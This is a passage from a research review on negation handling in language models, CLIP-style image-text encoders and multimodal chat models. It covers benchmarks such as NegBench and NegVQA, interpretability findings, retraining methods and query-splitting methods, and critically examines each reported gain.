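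Barreto and Jana report improvements of up to 3.17 percentage points overall and 25.14 points on distractor negation. Both gains come from Granite, a small model. The distractor warning prompt produced the overall gain, and the word warning prompt produced the gain on distractor negation. Even after the larger gain, Granite got only 32% of the distractor sentences right, when guessing would get about half.

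The gains on distractor sentences also seem to come partly at the expense of other sentences. The word warning raised the two Qwen models' scores on distractor sentences by 11 and 12 points, but their overall accuracy fell. A shift towards answering "True" could produce this pattern. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna labelled nearly every negated sentence in this dataset false, even the true ones. If most of the distractor sentences are true, a model with the same bias can improve on them by answering "True" more often, without understanding negation any better. GPT-2's results fit this explanation, since it scored 86% on distractor sentences but no better than guessing overall. Separate scores for true and false sentences would show whether the warnings did more than shift answers towards "True".

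Sentence order affected accuracy almost as much as content did. When Barreto and Jana put the distractor warning after the question instead of before it, accuracy fell by 2.4 points in the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 and rose by 2.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter version. Because reordering alone can change accuracy this much, a 3-point gain from one wording is hard to attribute to its meaning.

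Barreto and Jana suggest that accuracy depends on how much attention a model pays to negation words. They add up the attention to the last "no", "never" or "not" over all heads, layers and positions. This total correlated strongly with accuracy within each of five model families, but each correlation rests on three models, and larger models tend to have higher totals because they have more heads and layers. Comparing prompts on the same model is a better test, and it doesn't support the idea well. Granite was most accurate overall with the distractor warning, which lowered its attention total from 492 to 434.

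### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning in steps lets a model rephrase a negated question before judging it. This reduced negation errors in the older models that Kim and colleagues tested and in the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The reasoning only helps if it comes before the answer. In the ethical audit, the models chose "agree" or "disagree" before writing their explanation, which led many small models to give explanations that contradicted their decisions. Asking for the explanation first would be an easy way to find out how many of those errors reasoning prevents.

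Recent benchmarks leave the effect of reasoning unclear. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether their closed models used it. In the probability study, reasoning was off where possible and at the lowest setting for GPT-oss, so Sonnet's 17.5% is little evidence of how it would do with reasoning on. Vrabcová and colleagues had their models answer immediately.

A controlled test would give one model the same negated questions with reasoning on and off. None of these studies does that with a current model that can switch its reasoning on and off. CondaQA, a reading test from 2022, would suit this purpose well. It contains passages with a negation, along with edited versions that paraphrase the negation, change its scope or remove it, and uses the same questions for each version. A model that ignores negation would fail to change its answer when the negation is removed, while one that reverses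 its answer at every "not" would get some of the paraphrases wrong. Running CondaQA in both modes would therefore show whether reasoning improves understanding or only makes the model react more strongly to the word.

Elkins and Chun provide the closest available comparison, between two variants of Grok 4.1. The reasoning variant had an index of 0.20, 57% lower than the non-reasoning variant's 0.47. On the simple pair, the reasoning variant's agreement rates mirrored each other almost exactly, as a consistent view requires. Elkins and Chun conclude that deliberation "helps substantially", which is plausible, but one pair of models is limited evidence. With only 14 dilemmas, the confidence intervals overlap (0.06 to 0.40 and 0.25 to 0.71), and the variants may differ in more than whether they reason. The index also covers the compound proposals, so the reasoning variant's lower score may reflect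 more reliable handling of "not" or less influence from the mention of the daughter.

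## Negated queries in image-text encoders such as CLIP

An image-text encoder turns the whole caption, including any "no" or "without", into a single vector, and uses only that vector to match the caption with a picture. It can't work through a negated question in steps, as a chat model can.

### How CLIP matches pictures and captions

CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which produce vectors of the same length. It scores the match between a picture I and a caption t by the cosine similarity of f(I) and g(t):

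s(I, t) = f(I) · g(t) ÷ (‖f(I)‖ × ‖g(t)‖)

Because the encoders are separate, a search engine can compute the vectors of all its pictures in advance and then compute only one vector for each new query.

CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures with captions. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and makes each picture more similar to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption more similar to its own picture than to the other pictures:

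loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(Iᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(Iᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(Iᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(Iₖ, tᵢ)/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture i from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption i. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity.

An invented example shows why CLIP learns little about "no" from this loss. Suppose a batch of 30,000 pairs contains a photo of an empty street with the caption "a street with no cars". The photo's similarity is 0.30 to this caption and 0.15 to each of the others, which are all about different subjects. If τ is 0.01, the right caption is e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable as any single wrong one. The loss for choosing the caption is then only about 0.009, and CLIP needs only the word "street" to achieve it. If the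 batch also contained "a street with cars", with a similarity of 0.31, the loss would be about 1.3, and CLIP could reduce it only by using the "no".

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out that even very large batches rarely contain such a pair. Captions also seldom mention what is absent. The word "cars" therefore nearly always appears with pictures of cars, and it moves the vector for "a street with no cars" closer to those pictures. CLIP has had little training that would make "no" cancel this effect.

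A single query vector could in principle exclude cars by pointing away from the direction that pictures of cars have in common, so that a car would lower a picture's score. Sammani and colleagues doubt that one vector can do this reliably while also representing objects, their attributes and their positions.

### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,239 examples in 18 task variations, covering photographs, videos and chest X-rays. The photographs come mainly from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object, and VOC2007, which has 20 kinds. For these two sets, the researchers chose absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, because a caption that says an implausible object is absent would be too easy. A language model, LLaMA 3.1, then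 rephrased the captions to vary the wording.

In the retrieval task, the query is an ordinary caption with an exclusion added, such as a description of people making pies at a table, followed by a statement that there is no fork. The score is recall@5, the share of queries for which the right picture is among the first five results. On COCO, the exclusion lowered the recall of OpenAI's CLIP from 54.8% to 48.0%, and two versions of CLIP trained on other data lost 7.6 and 7.7 points. The losses were larger on synthetic pictures that come in pairs differing by one object. There, NegCLIP, a version retrained to be more sensitive to word order and relations, lost 23 points, and CoN-CLIP, a version retrained specifically on negation, lost 18.

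The other main task is to choose the right caption for a picture from four, so guessing would score 25%. On COCO, OpenAI's CLIP scored 39.2% and NegCLIP scored 28.6%. OpenAI's CLIP did much better on some kinds of question than others, and *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) measured these differences again. When the right caption only affirmed objects, CLIP chose it 69.1% of the time on COCO and 82.6% on VOC2007. When the right caption only denied an object, the scores were 6.8% and 3.3%.

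One of the VOC2007 questions shows how a score can fall so far below chance. The picture contains a motorbike and no person. The four options amount to "no person" (the correct answer), "a person but no motorbike", "a person" and "no motorbike". A model that matches only the nouns will choose "no motorbike", because it is the only option that mentions the motorbike without mentioning a person. When the correct answer only states what is absent, it names nothing in the picture, so such a model will almost never choose it.

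Alhamoud and colleagues found that most of the models often chose negated captions that were false, apparently because they treated "no motorbike" much like "motorbike". The term "affirmation bias" can therefore mislead, since it suggests that the models avoid negated captions.

Alhamoud and colleagues also report that neither larger nor newer encoders did better. They compared versions of CLIP with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters. In an appendix, the largest scored well above the smallest on COCO (32% against 24%) and VOC2007 (38% against 27%), which would suggest that size helps somewhat. However, the same appendix lists OpenAI's CLIP at 16% on COCO, while the main results list it at 39%. Two later papers also got 39%, so the appendix is hard to rely on. Newer encoders haven't solved the problem. Pokhrel and colleagues measured 25.1% for a large version of SigLIP 2, the successor to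 Google's SigLIP encoder.

The medical results are the most worrying in practice, since radiology reports often contain sentences such as "no evidence of pneumonia". *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested three encoders built for chest X-rays with the prompts "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". It measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray that fits the prompt than to a random one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model that ignores "no" ranks the X-rays in the same order for both prompts, so its AUC on the negated prompt should be 1 minus its AUC on the plain one.

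| Model | Plain prompt | Negated prompt, if the model ignored "no" | Negated prompt, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.313 | 0.340 |
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.429 |

The negation has almost no effect on KAD and MedKLIP. It affects CARZero substantially, but CARZero still ranks the X-rays incorrectly more often than correctly.

### Seven languages

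Moraitaki and colleagues translated the 5,914 COCO questions into six more languages with Google Translate, and native speakers checked 30 of the translations in each language. The table shows the percentage of questions answered with the correct caption. Random guessing gives 25%, as before.

| Language | CLIP | SigLIP | MultiCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 33.6 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
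| Chinese | 25.5 | 31.9 | 42.5 |
| Russian | 20.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Greek | 18.0 | 28.1 | 38.9 |
| Arabic | 15.7 | 28.3 | 40.6 |
| Tagalog | 11.8 | 27.2 | 41.6 |

MultiCLIP, which was built for many languages, handles negated queries about as well in all of them as CLIP does in English. Multilingual training has made the scores more even across languages, but they are still poor.

CLIP scores lowest in Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, although Moraitaki and colleagues emphasize its poor results in languages with non-Latin scripts. They did not test the same pictures with captions without negation, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from negation rather than CLIP's weak vocabulary outside English. But a model that understood none of the words would score about 25%, so CLIP's 11.8% in Tagalog suggests that it recognizes some of the nouns and matches them without regard to the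 negation.

### Where CLIP loses the negation

The text encoder might fail to encode "no" at all, or it might encode the word in a way that has too little effect on the final vector. To find out which, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, examined the 12 layers of CLIP's text encoder. They used the VALSE test, in which CLIP chooses between two captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

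They used activation patching, copying one internal vector at a time from the negated caption into the run on the plain caption and measuring how much of the negation's effect this reproduced. When the plain caption is the correct one, the measure is

effect = (s(plain) − s(plain, with one vector replaced)) ÷ (s(plain) − s(negated))

where s is the similarity to the picture. An effect of 1 means that this one vector carries everything "no" does to the score.

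In the cases CLIP got clearly right, the effect was almost entirely at the word "no" up to layer 3 of the encoder. At layer 4 it moved to the last two tokens, the full stop and an end marker. From layer 8 onward it was concentrated in the end marker, which supplies the caption's final vector. When the negated caption was the correct one, the noun after "no" also carried part of the effect.

Quantmeyer and colleagues also looked for attention heads that respond to "no". About 8% of the heads responded noticeably, most of them in early layers and the strongest in layer 4. These heads behaved the same way whether CLIP was right or wrong, and the strength of their attention to "no" hardly correlated with the final score. CLIP's errors therefore don't seem to come from a failure to attend to the word.

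Sammani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had a language model negate captions from a set of 4,000, then trained a simple classifier to tell the original captions from the negated ones using the internal vector at the end marker. By layer 4, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on captions it hadn't seen, in all three sizes of CLIP they tested. It did worse on the late layers than on the middle ones.

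The difference is much harder to see in the final vectors. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted them in two dimensions, CLIP's vectors for plain and negated captions overlapped, while those of a text-only encoder formed separate groups. *Not Just What's There* (2026) has a similar plot, in which the two captions of each pair lie close together but look separable. Such plots can hide small differences, and CLIP's 68.6% on VALSE shows that its output retains some information about "no".

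The encoder therefore contains the information about negation, but its output makes too little use of it. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in language models, where the middle layers process a negation that the answer doesn't reflect. PeakPatch, one of the more successful repairs, relies on this information in the encoder. Pokhrel and colleagues describe it as a small network that corrects CLIP's scores using intermediate representations, and they report 74.3% accuracy on the COCO questions. The added network also has to learn something itself, so this score doesn't show that CLIP had already fully processed the negation.

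This evidence has an important gap because a classifier can detect "no" in a caption without identifying what the word negates. "A street with cars but no people" and "a street with people but no cars" both contain "no", but a search engine has to tell them apart. In Alhamoud and colleagues' plots, CLIP's vectors for such mixed captions overlapped. Training a classifier to identify which of the two objects is negated would show whether the middle layers also keep that information.

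Sammani and colleagues also tried to make CLIP use what it has. The classifier's weights define a direction in the space of internal vectors, and they pushed the caption's vector along it in every layer:

new h = (1 − α) × h + α × ‖h‖ × w

Here h is the vector at the end marker, w is the negation direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. They tested this by searching 25,000 pictures with 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". A multimodal chat model judged whether the top result showed the right scene without the excluded object. The push raised the success rate from 44.9% to 54.3% without retraining CLIP.

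They report that this beats every retrained model they compared, but for the top result that is true with only one of their three judges. With the other two, a CLIP model retrained on NegBench's synthetic captions was slightly ahead, by 55.9% to 53.7% and by 55.0% to 54.0%. Why the push works is also unclear. The direction is the same for every query, so it can't contain information about cashiers. It might strengthen the encoder's own handling of "no" in later layers, or it might simply favour emptier scenes. Applying the same push to "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart and a cashier" would help to distinguish these explanations, because if it favours emptier scenes, cashiers should disappear from those results too.

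### Retraining on negated captions

If CLIP has seen too few negated captions, the obvious remedy is to train it on more. In *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write a false, negated version of each of 228,246 captions. For example, "A woman walks her dog on the beach" became "A woman walks on the beach without her dog". They then retrained CLIP's text encoder, keeping the image encoder frozen, to produce CoN-CLIP.

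Its loss is the average of three parts. In the first, each picture Iᵢ has to pick its true caption cᵢ from a batch of M true captions and their M negated versions c′:

L₁ = −(1/M) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(Iᵢ, cᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ ( exp(s(Iᵢ, cₖ)/τ) + exp(s(Iᵢ, c′ₖ)/τ) ) ]

This supplies the contrast that ordinary batches lack. The second part adds distractor pictures that roughly fit the negated captions, and the model has to match each true caption to its own picture rather than to a distractor. In the third part, the model has to match each distractor picture to its negated caption.

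On 40,000 held-out examples, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 99.7%. But the caption with "no", "not" or "without" is always wrong in this test, so a model can get a nearly perfect score by rejecting any caption that contains one of these words. The first part of the loss rewards the same shortcut, and training on that part alone gave 99.76%. The third part, where negated captions are correct, evidently didn't prevent the model from learning the shortcut. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP gives negated captions almost the same vector regardless of what they negate. CoN-CLIP's published score on NegBench's COCO questions is 24.4%, below that of the original CLIP.

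Singh and colleagues offer a classification test as further evidence that CoN-CLIP understands negation. With the prompt "this is not a photo of a {class}", CLIP still chose the class in the picture nearly as often as with the plain prompt, while CoN-CLIP's accuracy fell by 62 points. Accuracy should fall if a model understands negation, but the shortcut would also lower it, because if all the negated prompts have nearly the same vector, the model's choice among them is close to random. CoN-CLIP did keep its ability to classify with plain prompts, where its accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points across eight datasets and three model sizes.

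To make negated captions that are true, Alhamoud and colleagues started with about 10 million captioned pictures. They used LLaMA 3.1 to propose objects missing from each picture, checked with an object detector that the objects were absent, and generated about 30 million captions that mention both what is present and what is missing. They also generated about 40 million captions for a second kind of training, in which CLIP chooses the right caption from four. The table shows the results for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, in percent.

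| Extra training | Recall@5, ordinary captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Choice of caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| The original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and choice training | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

The abstract reports a 10% increase in recall on negated queries, which corresponds to the rise from 48.0% to 57.8%. Training on the original captions, without added negations, gives about two thirds of that gain (second row), and the negated captions add the remaining 3.3 points. The whole improvement in choosing captions also comes from the negated captions, because training on the original captions alone lowered that score.

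Choice training further improves the choice of captions but makes retrieval worse. With both kinds of training, recall on negated captions is lower than after training on the original captions alone. On video search, recall is even lower than with the unmodified CLIP, at 46.9% versus 50.6% for ordinary captions and 43.9% versus 45.8% for negated ones.

The remaining errors are also concentrated where they matter most, in captions that are purely denials. In the scores Pokhrel and colleagues compiled, the model with both kinds of training chose the right COCO caption of this kind only 33.2% of the time. This is far better than 6.8% but not much better than guessing, even though the training and test captions were produced in much the same way.

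*Know "No" Better* (2025) retrains only CLIP's text encoder, using generated captions, so that the resulting model, NegationCLIP, stays compatible with systems built on the original. Its developers report no loss of performance on standard image classification and retrieval tests. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) generates negated captions during training, which saves the time and computing needed to prepare a fixed dataset.

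Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *HANCLIP*, used only 20,000 of Singh and colleagues' examples. They added true captions that contain negation words, such as "It is not false that" followed by the original caption, which should discourage a model from rejecting every caption with a "not". But these additions leave the meaning unchanged, so a model could learn to ignore them, whereas it has to use the "no" to understand "a street with no cars". Le and colleagues report average gains of more than 17% in negated retrieval and nearly 4.4% in choosing captions, with ordinary performance preserved or improved.

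Kim and Lee blame the contrastive loss. Any given disease is absent from most chest X-rays in their data, so "no evidence of disease" fits nearly all of them and a model learns little from it. They replaced the contrastive loss with multiple-choice questions, both from image to text and from text to image. CARZero's AUC on negated prompts rose from 0.429 to 0.836, and MedKLIP's from 0.340 to 0.822. On PadChest, a dataset they didn't train on, CARZero improved about as much, but MedKLIP stayed at 0.49.

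### Splitting the query

Another approach uses CLIP only to recognize what is present, which it does well. The system splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into a wanted part, "a kitchen", and an unwanted part, "a toaster". It then scores each part separately with an unchanged CLIP model and combines the results.

*SpaceVLM* (2025) introduces one such method, which requires no training. A language model, which needs only about a billion parameters, splits the query, and the method represents the negation as a region of the vector space instead of a single point. Moraitaki and colleagues tested it in all seven languages, using a threshold of 0.92 from English data. It raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.3% to 62.5% in English and from 11.8% to 50.7% in Tagalog, but only from 15.7% to 16.6% in Arabic. In Chinese, it lowered SigLIP's accuracy from 31.9% to 12.4%.

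Moraitaki and colleagues attribute the pattern to grammar because the method works best in languages that, like English, negate with an independent particle. Their grouping is debatable, since Russian and Chinese also negate with separate words but gained little or nothing. As they acknowledge, the threshold and the splitting were both designed for English, and either could explain much of the difference.

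Pokhrel and colleagues' method, Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring (NAES), has a scoring rule that is easy to follow. A text model with 2 million parameters finds the negated phrase and deletes it. CLIP then scores the picture against the rest of the query, which gives A, and against "a photo of a toaster", which gives e. The final score is

A′ = A + 0.3 × (c − e) × sigmoid((A − μ) ÷ σ)

The reference value c separates similarities that suggest a toaster is present from those that suggest it is absent. The researchers estimated c from 300,000 other pictures that an object detector had labelled. The sigmoid, a function that rises from 0 to 1, limits the correction for pictures that don't match the rest of the query. Its parameters μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of typical matching scores.

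Suppose that c is 0.24, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.03. A picture of a kitchen with a toaster has A = 0.280 and e = 0.27, and a picture of a kitchen without one has A = 0.275 and e = 0.21. Ranking by "a kitchen" alone wrongly puts the picture with the toaster first. The correction lowers its score to about 0.273 and raises the other picture's score to about 0.281, so the picture without the toaster ranks first.

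If the whole caption is a denial, such as "no chair", nothing remains after the deletion. NAES then mirrors the evidence for a chair around another reference value of the same kind:

score = 2c − e

When c is 0.24, strong evidence for a chair (0.28) gives a score of 0.20, and weak evidence (0.21) gives 0.27. A second version, for multiple-choice questions, instead compares the evidence for all the objects mentioned in the four options.

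The table compares the published results that Pokhrel and colleagues list for OpenAI's CLIP on NegBench's COCO questions. The columns show the type of correct caption, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Affirms only | Affirms and denies | Denies only | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 69.1 | 39.3 | 6.8 | 39.3 |
| CoN-CLIP | 15.6 | 25.3 | 32.9 | 24.4 |
| CLIP with Alhamoud and colleagues' full training | 73.1 | 54.7 | 33.2 | 54.2 |
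| SpaceVLM | 77.4 | 50.0 | 71.8 | 66.3 |
| PeakPatch | 98.1 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 74.3 |
| NAES | 76.8 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 70.3 |
| NAES, comparing the options | 76.6 | 75.5 | 84.5 | 78.7 |

The three methods that leave CLIP unchanged do far better than retraining, especially on pure denials. In the last row, NAES uses the other answer options as clues, which a search engine couldn't do. NAES's accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 16 points with six or eight options, although more options make the task harder anyway. For pure denials, NAES matches objects to the 80 COCO categories, which suits this benchmark but wouldn't help with a query like "no logos".

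NAES doesn't worsen ordinary retrieval, because a query without a negation keeps its original CLIP score. It is slower, though, taking 1.7 times as long as CLIP per search and 4.6 times as long per multiple-choice question. It also can't handle every negation. Evidence that a picture contains a camera is of little use for the query "a skier not looking at the camera", and there may be no evidence of a toaster that is behind a kettle.

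### What the retrieval scores measure

Pokhrel and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, and the results raise doubts about negated retrieval as a test. On COCO, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 25.0% of the negated captions. Deleting the negated phrase raised this to 29.4%, close to the 30.4% for the original captions. Combining two phrasings of the query raised it to 31.7%, and penalizing the unwanted object added only 1.5 points more.

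A system that deletes "no fork" from a query without interpreting it will return pictures with forks as readily as pictures without them. Yet the deletion recovers most of the recall that CLIP lost to the exclusion. The rest of a long caption usually identifies the picture, so the exclusion does harm mainly by adding a misleading noun. A model can therefore improve its recall on negated captions just by giving less weight to the negated phrase. Choosing captions is a stricter test in this respect, because NAES scored 0.1% on pure denials when the negated phrases were deleted.

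Sammani and colleagues object to the same metric for a different reason. Recall counts only one picture per caption as correct, although many COCO pictures show, for example, a clean kitchen with no person in it. They instead asked a multimodal chat model first whether the top result showed the right scene, and then whether it contained the excluded object. The table gives their percentages on NegBench's negated captions, and its last column divides the second percentage by the first.

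| Model | Right scene | Right scene, object absent | Object absent, given the right scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| CoN-CLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP with NegBench's synthetic captions | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

NegCLIP's clear lead comes from finding the right scene more often. When the scene is right, the four models leave out the unwanted object almost equally often. Even the original CLIP does so 85% of the time, probably because most pictures of a given scene don't contain the object anyway.

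How well CoN-CLIP does relative to CLIP also depends on the queries. On these long captions, it finds the right scene as often as CLIP does. People searching for pictures tend to write short queries, like those of Sammani and colleagues, where the negation makes up more of the text. On those queries, CoN-CLIP's top result satisfied the whole query only 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for CLIP.

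## Negated questions and captions in multimodal chat models

Multimodal chat models often keep their original answer when "not" is added to a question about a picture. They do this even though, unlike image-text encoders, they pass the question to a full language model.

### Where a negation can get lost

Most multimodal chat models have three parts. An image encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the picture into a set of vectors. A small connecting layer, called a projector, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes the answer.

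CLIP's difficulty with negation arises in its text encoder. Multimodal chat models don't use that encoder, so they don't inherit the problem directly, but they can still mishandle negation at other points.

The image features may lack a fact the answer depends on, such as whether there is a toaster on the counter. This is most likely with small objects. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs*, report that even Claude Opus 4.5 can fail to confirm that something is absent from a satellite or aerial image. The language model may also misread the question, for example by applying "not" to the wrong words. Or it may process the "not" but still choose the answer it would give without that word, as Zhou and colleagues found in text models.

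Paired prompts help separate poor vision from the other two causes. "Which animal is standing?" and "Which animal is not standing?" require much the same information from the picture, so if a model answers only the first correctly, poor vision is probably not the cause.

There is also some evidence from model internals that chat models detect absences but fail to use that information in their answers. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) found that the models often treat a word in the prompt as part of the image when nothing in the image matches it, even though a subset of their feed-forward neurons consistently signals the mismatch. The finding concerns words for absent things, though, not the word "not".

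### NegVQA

The NegVQA benchmark (Zhang et al., 2025) contains 7,379 two-choice negated questions about images. The researchers started from 9,018 multiple-choice questions in 20 existing datasets, which cover everyday photographs, charts, documents, text in images and reasoning problems. GPT-4o negated the questions, changing as little else as possible, and rejected those it couldn't sensibly negate, such as "Find the value of x." The researchers checked 100 of the results by hand and found 97 correct. One of the other three had no valid negation, and in the remaining two GPT-4o had negated a condition instead of the question.

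In one item, the original question about a pictured book was "Who wrote this book?" and the correct answer was "Samuelis Pufendorfii". Zhang and colleagues changed the question to "Who did not write this book?" They kept the original answer as an option alongside a randomly chosen wrong one, "Joannem Amstelodami", which became the correct answer.

A model's answers to both versions give a clue to what went wrong. If it answers "Pufendorfii" twice, it has identified the author but ignored "not". If it answers "Amstelodami" and then "Pufendorfii", it has the wrong author but has applied "not" correctly. If it answers "Amstelodami" twice, it has made both mistakes and gets the negated question right by accident. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, since guessing can produce any of these patterns.

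Zhang and colleagues tested 20 open models from seven families and told them to reply with only the letter of an option. On average, accuracy was 29.7 percentage points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. The table gives the accuracy in percent for six of the families, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Original questions | Negated questions |
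|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 7, 13 | 55.3, 67.0 | 28.9, 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 1.3, 7 | 75.0, 79.8 | 37.2, 41.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7, 13 | 73.3, 74.3 | 47.9, 40.3 |
| Cambrian | 8, 13, 34 | 83.8, 83.6, 87.4 | 55.7, 50.3, 59.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2, 7, 72 | 85.4, 88.8, 92.2 | 53.4, 57.2, 72.7 |
| Molmo (7B-O version) | 1, 7, 72 | 80.7, 81.3, 87.5 | 32.2, 38.6, 74.5 |

Zhang and colleagues name Qwen2-VL-72B as the best model, but Molmo-72B does better on negated questions in their detailed results. They answered 100 of these questions themselves and got 89 right. Of the other 11, nine required specialist knowledge they lacked and two were faulty.

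As in Jang and colleagues' test, the two scores of a model that ignores the negation add up to 100%. The sum is 112% for DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, which is close to complete blindness, and 165% for Qwen2-VL-72B. Qwen2-VL-72B must have answered both questions correctly in between 64.9% and 72.7% of pairs, which gives an answer change rate between 70% and 79%. InstructBLIP-7B's scores add up to only 84%, which ignoring "not" can't explain. Some of its replies may have matched neither option.

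Poor vision explains few of the best models' errors on negated questions. Qwen2-VL-72B got 27.3% of the negated questions wrong but only 7.8% of the originals, so it had answered the original correctly for at least 71% of the negated questions it missed. The gap also depends on the type of question. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 91.8% on questions about text in images, and from 93.6% to 71.7% on general questions. The model answered most of the originals in both groups correctly, so the wording of the negated questions is a likelier reason for the difference than the pictures.

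### Size and training data

The evidence for a U-shaped trend with size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues explain the trend by the same two skills as in text models. Cambrian's scores fell and then rose. VILA1.5, the family missing from the table, scored 39.6%, 56.7%, 51.4% and 73.2% on general negated questions as size increased, so its scores rose overall with one dip. LLaVA-1.5's scores only fell, and the other four families mostly improved with size.

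The gap between two Molmo models with 7 billion parameters is larger than any of these dips. Molmo-7B-O scored 38.6% on the negated questions and Molmo-7B-D scored 55.3%, although their scores on the original questions were similar. Both use CLIP's image encoder, but Molmo-7B-O uses OLMo as its language model and Molmo-7B-D uses Qwen2, which is good evidence that much of the failure lies in the language model. The comparison also shows that a change of language model within a family could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

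Zhang and colleagues suggest that chat models' training data contains too little negation, noting that only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain "not". But LLaVA's language model was trained on a great deal of text containing "not" before it learned to process images. Training the same model on more negated conversations would test their explanation.

The newer Qwen3-VL family shows a similar dip, at 8 billion parameters, on RS-Neg, Han and colleagues' benchmark of satellite and aerial images. Models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 64.6%, 77.1%, 71.5% and 77.7% on its negated yes-or-no questions.

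### Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting

If a chat model sees the answer but misapplies "not", better instructions might be enough to correct it. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, tested this in October 2026 with a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o negates a few hundred questions from an existing dataset, and the researchers swap the correct and incorrect answers, as in NegVQA.
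2. For each new question, a program replaces the specific content with placeholders. "Which animal is not standing?" becomes the skeleton "Which X is not Y?"
3. If the skeleton is new, the chat model sees three solved examples with a similar structure and writes a one-sentence strategy for such questions. The program stores the strategy for later use.
4. The chat model receives the skeleton and strategy, followed by the picture and the question.

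The researchers tested the method on NegVQA and on DNVQA, their own set of 1,000 questions that express negation without words like "not", as in "Which object is missing from the table?" The table shows accuracy in percent for the five open models.

| Model | NegVQA, plain prompt | NegVQA, with the method | DNVQA, plain prompt | DNVQA, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1 | 79.1 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
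| Qwen3VL-8B | 70.6 | 75.5 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2 | 76.3 | 60.6 | 66.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 51.0 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 56.9 |

GPT-4o, the only closed model in the study, improved from 56.6% to 64.2% on DNVQA. On every model, the method also beat the plain prompt, a prompt with four solved examples, and a fixed rule for negated questions.

Even with the plain prompt, the newer models with 8 billion parameters did much better on NegVQA than most earlier models of similar size. Qwen3VL-8B scored 70.6%, compared with 57.2% for Qwen2-VL-7B in the original study. The two studies may have used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison is only rough. The smallest Qwen models showed no similar improvement, as the older one scored 53.4% and the newer one 51.0%.

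The method takes little compute to run because questions with the same skeleton share a strategy. Each of the three models the researchers timed wrote fewer than 500 tokens of strategies for 1,000 NegVQA questions. Writing a new strategy for every question took about 40 times as long and changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Seeing or reading?

Adding text to a prompt can't put missing information into the image features. InternVL3-8B's 14-point gain on NegVQA must therefore come mainly from changes in how the model processes the question or selects its answer.

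However, the gain doesn't show that the model now understands "not", because a model can improve by learning the benchmark's convention. The stored strategies are mostly instructions to choose the wrong option. For "What X is not Y?", the strategy is to pick "the option that specifies the incorrect attribute or action", which is by construction the right choice for every sound NegVQA question.

Cai and colleagues also tested randomly chosen skeletons and strategies, which often don't fit the question. These still raised InternVL3-8B's score from 65.1% to 76.1%, which is 11 of the 14 points gained with the full method. For LLaVA-OneVision2-8B, they gave 2.2 of the 3.1 points, but for Qwen3VL-8B only 0.4 of 4.9. Cai and colleagues conclude that the strategy has to match the question. That holds for Qwen3VL-8B, but for the other two models a general reminder to pick the wrong option accounts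 for most of the benefit. A test that included questions where "not" leaves the answer unchanged would show whether the method does more than give that reminder.

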